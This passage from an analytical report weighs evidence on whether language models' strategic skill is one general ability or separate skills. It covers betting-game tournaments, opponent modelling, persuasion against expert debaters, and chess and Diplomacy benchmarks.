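where α is a player's strength in chips per game and ε is luck. Least squares finds the strengths that best fit all the matches together, with the average strength set to zero. A model that happened to face weak opponents gets no credit for them.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest strength, 0.72, but GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro were all within a tenth of a chip of it. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest, −2.56, which was two chips below the next model. This outlier strongly affects many of the statistics that follow.

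A single rating per model describes the results well. Of the 47 pairs of models that met, 41 had an average margin in the direction the ratings predict, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant. But rating the models by wins instead of chips produced a ranking that correlated with the original at only 0.77, because some models often win small pots and others occasionally win large ones. The researchers prefer chips because the prompt told the models to win as many as possible. That seems fair, but it means the ranking depends partly on a decision about what counts as playing well.

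### How much a model's average explains

If strategic ability were a single trait, a model strong in one of these games should be about equally strong in the others. The researchers test this by splitting the variance in strength across all 600 combinations of model and game into a main effect and an interaction. The main effect is the variance of the models' averages. The interaction is the remaining variance, which measures how far each model's strength in particular games departs from its own average.

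Subtracting an estimate of noise leaves a main effect of 0.76 and an interaction of 0.26, a ratio of 0.34 (95 percent interval 0.20 to 0.54). About half of the raw interaction was noise. Without Llama, the ratio rises to 0.65 (95 percent interval 0.14 to 1.31).

If every game has about the same spread of strengths, these ratios imply that two games picked at random should correlate across models at 1 / (1 + ratio), which is 0.75 for all twelve models and 0.61 without Llama. Epoch AI's median correlation between ordinary benchmarks was 0.73. Two betting games from the same generator therefore correlate about as strongly as a mathematics test and a coding test do, even though the betting games look far more alike. Epoch AI's models span a wider range of ages, which raises its figure, but the split alone gives no sign that strategic games correlate more strongly with each other than benchmarks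 in general do.

A factor analysis of the same data found one significant common factor, which accounted for 38 percent of the variance. This does not mean that 38 percent of the difference between models comes from strategic ability. Nor does it mean that the strategic trait is weak, although the figure is lower than the 75 percent that Haznitrama and colleagues found for ordinary benchmarks.

The researchers first standardised each model's scores across the 50 games, so that every model had an average of zero. This removed the differences in overall strength that a trait of strategic ability would explain, and left only how each model's results vary from game to game. The analysis therefore treats the games as the test-takers and the models as the tests, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The factor describes which games separate strong models from weak ones, and its scores correlate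 at 0.73 with temporal contingency. Overall strength is measured separately, in the variance split, where it accounts for about 75 percent of model differences with Llama in the pool and 60 percent without it.

### Carrying the ranking to new games

Better evidence for the view comes from games outside the original 50. Shadarevian and colleagues drew ten new games from the generator and recorded their predictions of each model's strength before any match. The rank correlation between predicted and actual strength was 0.96. It was 0.83 for ten card games without betting, in which players draft cards or play them for their effects.

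They then built six games outside the betting generator and had ten of the models play them. The third column of the table gives each game's published rank correlation with the original leaderboard. The last column gives each game's average correlation with the other five new games, calculated from the published strengths.

| New game | Content | With the leaderboard | With the other new games |
|---|---|---|---|
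| Hidden Agenda | Cards, with secret objectives, stealing and accusations | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Market Salad | Cards, drafted from a shared market | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Declare Race | Cards, with timing and bluffing | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Board game | Hexagonal map, with hidden areas and secret goals | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Market | Repeated competition between two firms | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Bargaining | Contract on four issues, with private values and talk | 0.82 | 0.70 |

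Averaging the six games raised the correlation with the leaderboard to 0.95, but this would happen whatever the common factor is, because averaging cancels the quirks of individual games. More surprisingly, bargaining (bottom row) correlates with the other games slightly better than average, and most strongly with the board game, at 0.83. Those correlations would be low if calculation and talk were separate skills.

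The negotiation result is weaker evidence against separate skills than it seems. The score is the difference between the two sides' earnings, which rewards taking a larger share of the deal. Models higher on the leaderboard did take more, but the total value of a deal to both sides followed the leaderboard less closely, at 0.54. Part of the skill was also simple arithmetic, since with one exception only the five weaker models accepted deals worth less to them than walking away.

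The single-game correlations are also high in large part because five of the ten models are clearly stronger than the other five. If a new game ranked the stronger five on top but ordered the models randomly within each group, its results would still correlate with the leaderboard at 0.76 on average, which is close to most of the single-game figures. The pooled correlation of 0.95 is harder to explain this way, because random ordering within the groups would produce one at least that high only about once in a hundred tries. Among the top five alone, the leaderboard and the pooled results correlate at 0.70, but a random ordering of five models would do at least that well about once in nine tries. The new games confirm which models are good at this kind of task, but they are much weaker evidence of which of the good ones is best. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, was fifth on the original leaderboard,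 but in the new games it came first in the board game, third in the market game and between sixth and eighth in the three card games.

### Play against a perfect opponent

Ratings only compare models with one another, so a high rating could mean that a model exploits the mistakes of the other models in the pool. Shadarevian and colleagues checked this by computing an equilibrium for 27 of the 50 games. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who takes each side in turn and follows the equilibrium can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

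Ten models played against it, and none came out ahead. The leading models broke even, and the three weakest lost almost a chip per deal. The researchers also scored 66,306 decisions from the tournament by how many chips each gave up compared with the best move, assuming equilibrium play from then on. GPT-6 Astra chose a move that gave up nothing 99 percent of the time, whereas most of the other leading models fell to between 87 and 95 percent in the hardest third of the games. So the leaderboard reflects the quality of play by an outside standard, at least on these games. The other 23 games are mostly too large to solve, and they include many of those that separate the models best.

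Equilibrium play is an imperfect sign of strategic skill because it ignores who the opponent is. In game 4968, the only cards are a jack, a queen and a king, and both players know who holds the queen. The other player has the jack or the king and may bet. In equilibrium, a player with the king always bets, a player with the jack bluffs nine times out of thirteen, and the holder of the queen does equally well by calling or folding. Astra worked this out and bluffed with the jack. But Llama always calls with the queen, so Astra lost six chips on each bluff against it. Astra came first overall but had a strength of −0.95 in this game.

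A good human player would stop bluffing an opponent who never folds. Models seem to reach the top of this leaderboard more through sound calculation under uncertainty than through insight into other players. A defender of the single trait could answer that calculation is the main part of strategic skill, but then coding and mathematics tests probably measure much of that skill too.

### Holding general capability fixed

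The comparison with LMArena, the chatbot leaderboard based on users' votes, therefore matters more than any of the transfer results. If general capability were the only link between the old and new games, holding it fixed should remove the correlation. Before looking up any LMArena scores, Shadarevian and colleagues chose a test that used the three new games all ten models had completed by then. The partial rank correlation between the original leaderboard and those games, controlling for LMArena score, was 0.98. Later, with all six games, it was 0.90, with an interval from 0.34 to 1.00.

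The second figure is easy to reproduce. The leaderboard and the new games correlate at 0.95, and LMArena correlates at 0.72 with each. The formula for partial correlation then gives

(0.95 − 0.72 × 0.72) / (1 − 0.72²) = 0.43 / 0.48 ≈ 0.90.

The partial correlation of 0.90, compared with the 0.44 predicted for a single strategic trait in the table earlier in this report, would be overwhelming support for such a trait if users' votes were a good measure of general capability. The LMArena scores used here are adjusted for style, which corrects some of the bias towards long and neatly formatted answers, but they still look odd at the top. GPT-6 Astra is one point below GPT-5.4, an older model from the same company. Among the five strongest models, LMArena's order is nearly the reverse of the leaderboard's, with a rank correlation of −0.9.

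General capability alone could produce all three correlations. If it correlated at 0.975 with both the original leaderboard and the new games, and at 0.74 with LMArena, the two sets of games should correlate at 0.975 × 0.975 = 0.95, and LMArena should correlate with each at 0.975 × 0.74 = 0.72. These match the observed values without any strategic trait. A correlation of 0.74 is low for a measure of general capability but not unusual, since some ordinary benchmarks in Ilić and Gignac's study had loadings below 0.7.

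The 0.975 correlation is the hardest part of this explanation to believe, because it implies that almost nothing is specific to games. However, the sample is ten models, so the true values of all these correlations could be somewhat lower.

The researchers point out that the same models deviate from their LMArena rank in both the old and new games. Astra and GPT-5.4 do better than their rank predicts, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Qwen 3.5 do worse. A separate strategic trait would cause this pattern, but so would LMArena ranks that misstate those four models' general capability. The ECI would be a much better control, and using it would require no new matches. If the partial correlation stayed near 0.9 with that control, it would be hard to argue that strategic skill is just general capability.

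### What the games have in common besides strategy

The shared engine is another possible source of agreement. All the new games run on the same software as the original 50, with the same kind of rulebook and the same way of answering. A model that has trouble following long, formal rules will do badly in all of them, however good its strategic judgement. There is some evidence of this for Llama, the weakest model. It falls behind as the state space grows, but its estimated deficit drops from 0.51 to 0.20 chips once the analysis accounts for rulebook length.

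The researchers have stronger evidence against the suspicion that models simply recognise poker. They measured how far each game is from Kuhn and Leduc poker, two miniature versions often used in research. The leading models' advantage was larger in games further from poker, whereas familiarity with poker would have made it larger in games closer to poker. After controlling for the five axes, distance made no clear difference.

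The 50 games also leave out cooperation, play with more than two players, and long relationships with the same opponent. The new market game adds repetition and the negotiation adds some common interest, but neither has a third player who could form an alliance or be turned against a rival. Any claim about strategic ability in general has to assume that those situations require the same skill.

No other group seems to have repeated the tournament. The nearest independent test uses different software, different games and three players at a time. In *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 480 matches in ten German-style board games, including Carcassonne and Azul. Each of the twelve participants combined one of nine models with one of four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. The researchers ranked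 the participants on nine games and compared that ranking with the one from the tenth, leaving out each game in turn. On average, 83.9 percent of pairs of participants were in the same order in both rankings. Kendall's rank correlation, roughly the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, averaged 0.664.

The interaction in these games is about 0.4 times the main effect, calculated from the published scores. The comparable figure in *GENSTRAT*, before its correction for noise, is 0.62. The two studies score games differently, so the comparison is rough, but scores seem at least as consistent across the published board games as across the generated card games. This supports a common ability, since the consistency across board games can't be due to the GENSTRAT engine. The study has no measure of general capability, so whether the ability is strategic remains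 open. The games also involve no negotiation, and models may have read about them in training.

Zhang and colleagues also found reversals that a single trait wouldn't predict. GPT-5.6 Terra finished ahead of 75 percent of its opponents in Century, Brass and Ark Nova but only 37 percent in Azul, Harmonies and Carcassonne. Changing the harness could matter as much as changing the game. Qwen3.8-Max beat 33 percentage points more of its opponents in Azul with the Qwen Code harness than with OpenCode, but 33 points fewer in Ark Nova. Each participant played only twelve matches per game, so luck could account for part of these differences. The researchers also picked out Terra's good and bad games after seeing the results.

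## The view that strategic skill is several separate skills

On the several-skills view, calculation, opponent modelling and persuasion are separate abilities, and a language model can be strong in one and weak in another. Similarly, some poker players know the odds but misread their opponents, while others read people well but can't do the arithmetic.

### A belief, a best response and a message

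The division follows from the way game theorists describe a decision. Suppose a player assigns probability b(s) to each thing s the opponent might do, and would earn u(a, s) by taking action a. Calculation means finding the action with the highest expected payoff,

Σ b(s) u(a, s),

summed over everything the opponent might do. What the player really earns on average is

Σ p(s | m) u(a, s),

where p(s | m) is the true probability that the opponent does s after hearing message m. A good opponent modeller has beliefs b close to the truth p. A good persuader finds a message m that shifts p in their own favour.

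For example, suppose a used car is worth 100 to a buyer, who can make the seller one take-it-or-leave-it offer. One seller in five accepts 50 or more, and the other four accept only 70 or more. An offer of 70 always succeeds and earns the buyer 30. An offer of 50 earns 50 one time in five, or 10 on average.

Dana calculates perfectly but mistakenly believes that four sellers in five accept 50. She expects an offer of 50 to earn 0.8 × 50 = 40 on average, so she offers 50, but she actually averages 10. Eli knows that most sellers want 70 but can't work out the best offer, so he offers 80 to be safe and earns 20, twice as much as Dana. The table also includes a buyer who gets both parts right and one who gets both wrong.

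| | Knows most sellers want 70 | Thinks most sellers accept 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates exactly | Offers 70, earns 30 | Offers 50, earns 10 (Dana) |
| Adds 10 to be safe | Offers 80, earns 20 (Eli) | Offers 60, earns 8 |

Exact calculation is worth 10 to a buyer with the right belief but only 2 to a buyer with the wrong one. Because the value of each skill depends on the other, a bargaining score doesn't divide neatly into a part for each skill.

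Suppose Dana first shows the seller an advert for a similar car at 50, and this persuades three in four of the stubborn sellers to accept 50. Four sellers in five now accept 50, as she believed all along, and she earns 40 on average. A buyer who calculates perfectly and has a perfectly accurate belief but says nothing to the seller earns only 30.

In *GENSTRAT*'s three-card game, GPT-6 Astra derived the equilibrium but made losing bluffs against Llama because it held a wrong belief about its opponent. GPT-5.4 derived the same equilibrium but folded to bets when it held the queen, which happened to be right because the other models almost never bluffed. Both models' results depended on what they assumed about the opponent.

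In practice the skills overlap. Dana needed some idea of what would impress a seller before she could choose her message, and to predict a clever opponent, a player has to calculate from the opponent's position. In the beauty contest, a standard laboratory game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, such as two-thirds, wins. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) describes the choice as forming a belief about what the others will do and then choosing the best response to it. A player who expects random picks, averaging 50, chooses 33. A player who expects everyone else to choose 33 chooses 22, and so on down to 0. In a large group where most people choose 33, someone who has reasoned all the way to 0 loses.

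### Calculation when the opponent's strategy is known

To test calculation alone, researchers have to remove the need to guess how the opponent will play. They can score play against a computed equilibrium, or tell the model exactly what the opponent will do.

*GENSTRAT* tried this with computer programs as opponents. Three language models wrote complete playing strategies for both seats in 20 of the games. Five models played against these programs with the program's full strategy added to the rulebook, and three of the five also played with the strategy hidden. On the same deals, knowing the strategy improved results by 0.72 chips a game (95 percent interval 0.19 to 1.30). The gain was 0.87 for GPT-5.4, 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.45 for Llama, though only GPT-5.4's was statistically significant by itself.

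For five games, the researchers also computed the best and worst possible responses to each program, then scored play from 0 (the worst response) to 1 (the best). Scores slightly above 1 are due to sampling error.

| Model | Tournament strength (chips per game) | Score, strategy disclosed | Score, strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.64 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.63 | 0.98 | Not played |
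| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.05 | 0.97 | Not played |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

When shown the opponent's strategy, four of the five models responded almost perfectly, including Gemma, which was only average in the tournament. GPT-5.4 and Claude scored 0.2 to 0.3 points lower when they had to guess the strategy. Llama scored the same either way, so its main weakness is calculation. The leaders' remaining weakness, at least in these small games, is their beliefs about the opponent. The several-skills view predicts this kind of difference.

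The hidden condition is a weak test of opponent modelling, though, because each match was a single deal against an unknown program. A model had almost nothing to learn from and could only start with a sensible guess.

The tournament ratings predicted results about equally well whether the opponent's program was disclosed or hidden. A model rated one chip higher won about 1.10 chips more against disclosed programs and 0.92 more against hidden ones, a difference well within the error. Llama's very low rating probably strongly influences both figures. If the models stay this far apart when the program is disclosed and there is nothing left to guess, the leaderboard probably measures mostly calculation. Someone who believes in separate skills could accept all of GENSTRAT's evidence for a common trait but interpret that trait as calculation.

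The reasoning that models wrote before their moves provides similar evidence. A language model scored 9,778 of these traces from 0 to 3 on how much they reasoned about the player's own hand, about later stages of the game and about the opponent. An extra point for reasoning about the hand was associated with a gain that was 1.15 chips larger in games where private cards matter most than in the other games. For planning, the gain was 0.93 chips larger in games with high temporal contingency. Reasoning about the opponent had no clear benefit even in games where the opponent's strategy matters most. The gain was larger in the top third of games on the relevant axis than in the bottom third, by 0.59 chips for reasoning about the hand, 0.69 for planning and 0.08 for reasoning about the opponent.

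Four judges from three model families reproduced this pattern on a sample of 869 traces. But a model may write more about its hand when the hand decides the game, and in that case the reasoning didn't win the chips. Neither positive result was statistically significant when the researchers used an earlier set of axes. The models also had no memory of previous deals, so they could seldom do more than guess about the opponent, even when they reasoned carefully.

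### Predicting an opponent and using the prediction

The simplest test of opponent modelling asks a model what the other player will do next and counts the correct answers. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this literal theory of mind, after the psychologists' term for understanding what others think and want. They argue that most benchmarks stop there and never check functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own play to the other player. They measure it by regret,

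regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ),

where rₜ is the player's reward in round t and r*ₜ is the reward for the best response to that opponent.

In one experiment, language models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly predicted 96.8 percent of the moves. If it had acted on its predictions, its regret (how far its score fell short of the best possible score) would have been about 0.05 points a round. Its actual regret was 0.97, almost the same as random play. In such games, the models could tell that the opponent always played rock, but still chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often. A current model would probably do much better, but the example shows why a test of prediction can't replace a test of play.

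*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) reports a similar gap in newer open models. The researchers had three models repeatedly play two-choice games against an opponent with a fixed habit, such as choosing A most of the time. They trained probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activations, to recover the opponent's habit. The probes were more accurate than the models' stated beliefs in four of five comparisons across the games, so a model's stated prediction may understate how much information about the opponent its activations contain.

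The models made poor use of this information. In about 95 percent of the two-choice games, the model would have earned more by playing the best response to the belief recovered by the probe. Llama 3.1 70B covered only 34 percent of the distance between random choice and optimal play. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the recovered beliefs into the prompt, the models' choices changed a lot but their payoffs did not reliably improve. The models seem to have modelled their opponents decently but calculated poorly. However, they had to give a one-letter answer with no written reasoning, which probably hurt calculation more than anything else.

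A player can also choose good moves while misunderstanding the opponent. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) studied a language model in repeated games where each side cooperates or defects. Against an opponent that moved at random, the model identified the opponent's strategy only 26 percent of the time but had an 87 percent chance of making the optimal move, because defecting is the safe choice against an unknown opponent. Misjudging the opponent did more harm against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. The model had misidentified the opponent by the end of almost half of those rounds, but it learned to cooperate in rounds where it identified the opponent correctly.

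Some models may barely represent the opponent's side of a game. In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) gave four open models 144 games covering every way two players can strictly rank the four outcomes of a two-choice game. They could tell from a model's activations which choice its own payoffs favoured, but did no better than chance at telling which choice the opponent's payoffs favoured. The models still chose the action that game theory recommends 71 to 89 percent of the time.

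The models did best when one choice was better whatever the opponent did, and three of the four did markedly worse as the games demanded more reasoning. People showed the same decline, so it may not be a sign of weak opponent modelling. After Ferraz and colleagues accounted for how strongly the payoffs favoured the recommended action, only Llama still showed a clear decline. A failed probe is also weak evidence that a model lacks the information, since this kind of probe finds only information that the model encodes in a simple form.

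Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, had three copies of Claude play 100 hands of poker against one another, varying whether the players could keep notes between hands and whether they received advice on poker strategy. The players wrote down models of their opponents in all ten sessions with notes and in none of the ten without. The poker advice barely affected how sophisticated the notes were, which fits the idea that reading opponents and knowing the game are separate skills.

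The notes were not very accurate. Of 56 labels describing an opponent's style, 55.4 percent matched the direction in which that opponent differed from the table, which could easily happen by chance. Since all the players were copies of one model, there may have been few real differences to find. Players with notes followed a standard strategy for opening bets 67 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for players with advice but no notes. Lin and Hou interpret the lower rate as deliberate exploitation of opponents, but with labels this unreliable, some of the deviations may have been mistakes.

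The notes did lead to bluffs aimed at particular people. One player wrote that an opponent called Doyle folds under pressure, then raised three times with a weak hand until he folded. Such bluffs occurred in 18.2 percent of hands when players had both notes and poker advice, and in 11.6 percent when they had only notes. These bluffs come close to persuasion, because a bet is a kind of message about one's cards. To test persuasion properly, researchers need to record what listeners believe or choose before and after a conversation and compare the change with that of a control group. In a bargaining game, they would also have to hold the offers fixed, as when Dana made the same offer with and without the advert. Otherwise a model could earn more through better arithmetic and look more persuasive than it is.

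### Whether the parts rise together across models

Calculation, opponent modelling and persuasion could be distinct skills and still improve together as models get better, just as people with long arms usually have long legs. A single score would then predict all three quite well, so the distinction would hardly matter for forecasting.

Most of the evidence for separate skills doesn't answer this objection, because it concerns what happens inside a single model. A weakness that every model shares doesn't answer it either, because it needn't change their ranking. For example, all three models that Sobotka and colleagues tested were bad at acting on their beliefs. Ferraz and colleagues compared two versions of the model Qwen2.5, one of which had received extra training to follow instructions. The payoffs were more strongly linked to the choice inside the trained version, but the two versions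 made the same choice in 555 of 576 cases. A difference that so rarely affects choices can do little to lower a correlation between game scores.

To answer the objection, researchers need to test different parts of strategic skill in the same models and find rankings that disagree. The rock-paper-scissors study is a small example. The rank correlation between predicting well and playing well, calculated from its published figures for eight models, is −0.36, so if anything the better predictors played worse. In the Llama 2 family, the chatbot versions predicted slightly worse than the raw text predictors and played slightly better. Riemer and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the raw versions learned only to predict what comes next. But all eight models predicted between 92 and 97 percent of moves, and most of the differences in regret were within the error. With only eight models,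 the correlation could easily be due to chance.

The larger data set in *GENSTRAT* gives the objection some support. If models had different mixtures of skills, some should do relatively well in games that depend on the opponent and others in games that depend on planning. That would produce at least two patterns in how results vary from game to game. The factor analysis found only one, because a second factor accounted for 16 percent of the variance, less than the 18 percent threshold for ruling out chance. But the test could have missed a weaker pattern, and single deals give opponent modelling little chance to matter.

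### Cognitive tests as predictors of game scores

Another approach is to measure narrow abilities directly and check which ones correlate with success in games. In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models on eleven abilities, including logic, planning, working memory and theory of mind. They compared the results with the models' scores on two question-answering benchmarks and a set of dialogue games. In one game, Private/Shared, the model plays a customer filling in a form with a service agent and must keep track of what the agent already knows.

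If dealing with another player requires separate skills, social tests should predict game scores better than exam scores, and some did. Emotional intelligence and working memory correlated significantly only with games. Logical and causal reasoning correlated with both kinds of score overall, and planning correlated more with the question-answering benchmarks. The table gives Kendall's rank correlations for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, and for the game Private/Shared.

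| Test | With MMLU | With Private/Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Working memory | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Emotional intelligence | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| Theory of mind | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Following instructions | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The several-skills view predicts the contrast between logical reasoning and emotional intelligence. This contrast holds across models, so it is more relevant to the objection than anything found inside one model. The working memory result is much weaker than it sounds, because 0.62 and 0.50 hardly differ, even though with eight models only 0.62 counts as significant.

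Oddly, the theory-of-mind test barely predicts performance on Private/Shared, the game most directly about what someone else knows. The same test correlates at 0.69 with a version of the word-guessing game Wordle in which another player comments on the guesses. With dozens of correlations and only eight models, some strange values will occur by chance, and the 0.98 for emotional intelligence could be partly luck too.

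Momentè and colleagues report correlations for five games, and the ability to follow instructions correlated with performance in all of them, at between 0.62 and 0.76. Part of the reason is the scoring, which multiplies the quality of play by the share of games the model completed. A model that keeps breaking the format therefore scores low however well it understands its partner. The games are also mostly cooperative, so a model that does well in them can work with a partner but might still be easy to bluff.

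## Whether good negotiators and persuaders also play board games well

People who think strategic capability consists of separate skills often cite chatbots that can talk someone out of a firm opinion but lose at simple board games. Researchers have measured both the persuasiveness and the poor play, but mostly in different models and against very different opponents. The contrast is evidence against a single strategic trait only if the most persuasive models tend not to be the best players.

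### Persuasion against expert humans

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 listeners. In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or a language model arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

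The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the control chat, and the language models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. The models also outperformed professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, by 5.9 points.

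In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased giving by 6.6 percent of the bonus, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 percent. Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect on opinion was no longer detectable.

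Much of the models' advantage came from writing more. Debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to human length and speed, their lead over the debaters, who by then had received about eight hours of coaching, disappeared. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89 percent of the variance in persuasive effect, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Still, the restricted models tied with some of the best debaters in the world, so volume and speed don't fully explain their skill.

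### Board games against programs

For board games, *BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models in eight games against ladders of conventional game programs. The level 0 program moves at random, and each higher level usually beats the one below in 70 to 90 percent of games. A model moves up if it wins at least half of its games at a level, not counting draws. The table shows the level at which each model got stuck in four of the games.

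| Model | Chess | Reversi | Gomoku (five in a row) | Two-player poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 4 | 5 | Beat every level |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

In chess, four of the five models lost all 32 games to the level 1 program. GPT-5.2 won three, drew 28 and lost one, then lost all 32 games at level 2. Levels aren't comparable between games, and the gaps between chess levels are especially large, but these are still poor results. Gemini 3 Pro led in each of the seven games other than chess.

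GPT-5.2 was the best of the five at chess and the worst at Reversi. Neither game involves talking, so a split between verbal skill and calculating skill can't explain the difference.

Language models' chess ratings on human scales have risen quickly. The best model in *LLM CHESS* (2025) was rated 758 on chess.com's scale, about the level of an average online player. In October 2026, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen) estimated ratings of 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1822 for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. These are on the scale of another website, Lichess, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2025 rating, but the difference in scales is very unlikely to account for a rise of over 1,400 points.

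Gemini's rating of 2201 is that of a strong amateur. The median grandmaster has a Lichess rating of 2730, and the Elo formula gives Gemini an expected score of between 4 and 5 percent against such a player. So current models don't generally lose simple games, and they match or beat human experts at persuasion, but they are still far weaker than human experts at chess.

### A gap in level is not a low correlation

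Suppose five models are more persuasive than 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95 percent of people and, in the same order, better at chess than 5, 10, 20, 40 and 50 percent. Every model is far better at persuasion than at chess, yet the rank correlation between the two is 1. These gaps don't affect the correlation because the calculation subtracts the average score on each test. To show that persuasion and chess are separate skills, researchers would have to find models that rank in a different order on each, with one model more persuasive than another but worse at chess.

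In the buying and selling game in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (Jeon, Suh and colleagues, 2025), models that did well as buyers also tended to do well as sellers. Six models from 2024 haggled over an item that cost the seller 40 and was worth up to 60 to the buyer. The seller won if the price was above 50, and the buyer won if it was below 50. Over 1,737 rounds, GPT-4 Turbo won 48 percent of its games as a buyer but only 8 percent as a seller. It ranked fifth out of six in both roles, so the gap in its win rates is not good evidence that buying and selling are different skills. The rankings in the two roles have a correlation of 0.83, calculated from the published win rates.

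Jeon and colleagues also present the results alongside scores on ordinary benchmarks, including the MMLU exams and HumanEval, a coding test. The table orders the models by win rate across both roles.

| Model | Wins as seller | Wins as buyer | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68% | 66% | Not given | 92.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60% | 63% | 85.9 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 50% | 88.7 | 90.2 |
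| DeepSeek-Chat | 42% | 50% | 88.5 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8% | 48% | 85.4 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5% | 42% | 78.9 | Not given |

They conclude that models with better benchmark scores generally negotiate better, with GPT-4 Turbo as a notable exception. Whether it is an exception depends on the benchmark. Among the five models with an MMLU score, GPT-4 Turbo came fourth both on MMLU and at negotiating. Among the five with a HumanEval score, it came third on HumanEval but last at negotiating. Win rates across both roles have a rank correlation of 0.70 with MMLU and 0.41 with HumanEval. Both correlations are consistent with bargaining ability mostly following general capability, but with only five models each, they could easily be due to chance.

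A bargaining score also reflects attitude. The researchers gave the models personas, and sellers told to be competitive won 65 percent of their games, compared with 15 percent for those told to be altruistic. This 50-point gap is almost as large as the gap between the best and worst models. Training a model to be agreeable may therefore lower its bargaining score without reducing its ability to bargain. Chess scores don't have this problem, because players don't give up pieces to be agreeable. This difference alone could make the correlation between bargaining and chess scores lower than the correlation between the underlying skills.

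### Talk and chess in the same models

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models, from 2024 and early 2025, on both kinds of task. The tasks included chess, planning puzzles, the cooperative card game Hanabi, and Diplomacy, a board game about conquering Europe in which players can make and break alliances.

Every model lost every chess game, even against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, so wins and losses can't rank them. Yao and colleagues also recorded how often each model's move was among the three that full-strength Stockfish rated best. For Diplomacy, they used another language model to judge how often other players accepted a model's proposals. They also counted the supply centres (the territories that decide the game) each model held at the end of games with and without negotiation. The table shows the five models with complete results.

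| Model | Chess moves in the top three | Diplomacy proposals accepted | Supply centres without talk | Supply centres with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48% | 42% | 16 | 16 |
| o1 | 46% | 67% | 17 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39% | 44% | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 36% | 41% | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 37% | 15 | 17 |

Chess and accepted proposals, the first two columns, have a rank correlation of 0.70, and GPT-4o comes last in both. But GPT-4o ended up with the most supply centres once talking was allowed, and the final column has no correlation with chess and a slightly negative one (−0.30) with accepted proposals. In these games, getting others to agree didn't reliably lead to gains. Five models are too few to establish any of these correlations, but the results don't show the expected trade-off between negotiating well and playing chess well.

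The OpenAI model o1 did much worse when players could negotiate, even though they accepted its proposals more often than anyone else's. Yao and colleagues suggest that heavy social interaction disrupted its planning. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that o1 planned well but attacked less, which would leave it with less territory in a game of conquest. With negotiation, it gave fewer orders, but 83 percent of its attacks succeeded, up from 44 percent without it, and its ordinary moves succeeded more often too. Its messages were the most peaceful of any model's.

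The Hanabi comparison is larger, covering nine models. Players can see everyone's cards except their own and rely on limited hints from partners, so the game depends on working out what others know. The models' average Hanabi scores and their chess move quality have a rank correlation of 0.65. Scores on the planning puzzles correlate at 0.70 with chess and 0.80 with Hanabi. All three figures are close to Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 for ordinary benchmarks, so general capability could account for them without any special link between strategic tasks.

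In *GENSTRAT*, which included newer models, the negotiation results also agreed closely with the board game results. Together, these studies suggest that models better at dealing with others also tend to be better at board games, though the samples are small and each negotiation test rewards something different.

### Why models do better at persuasion

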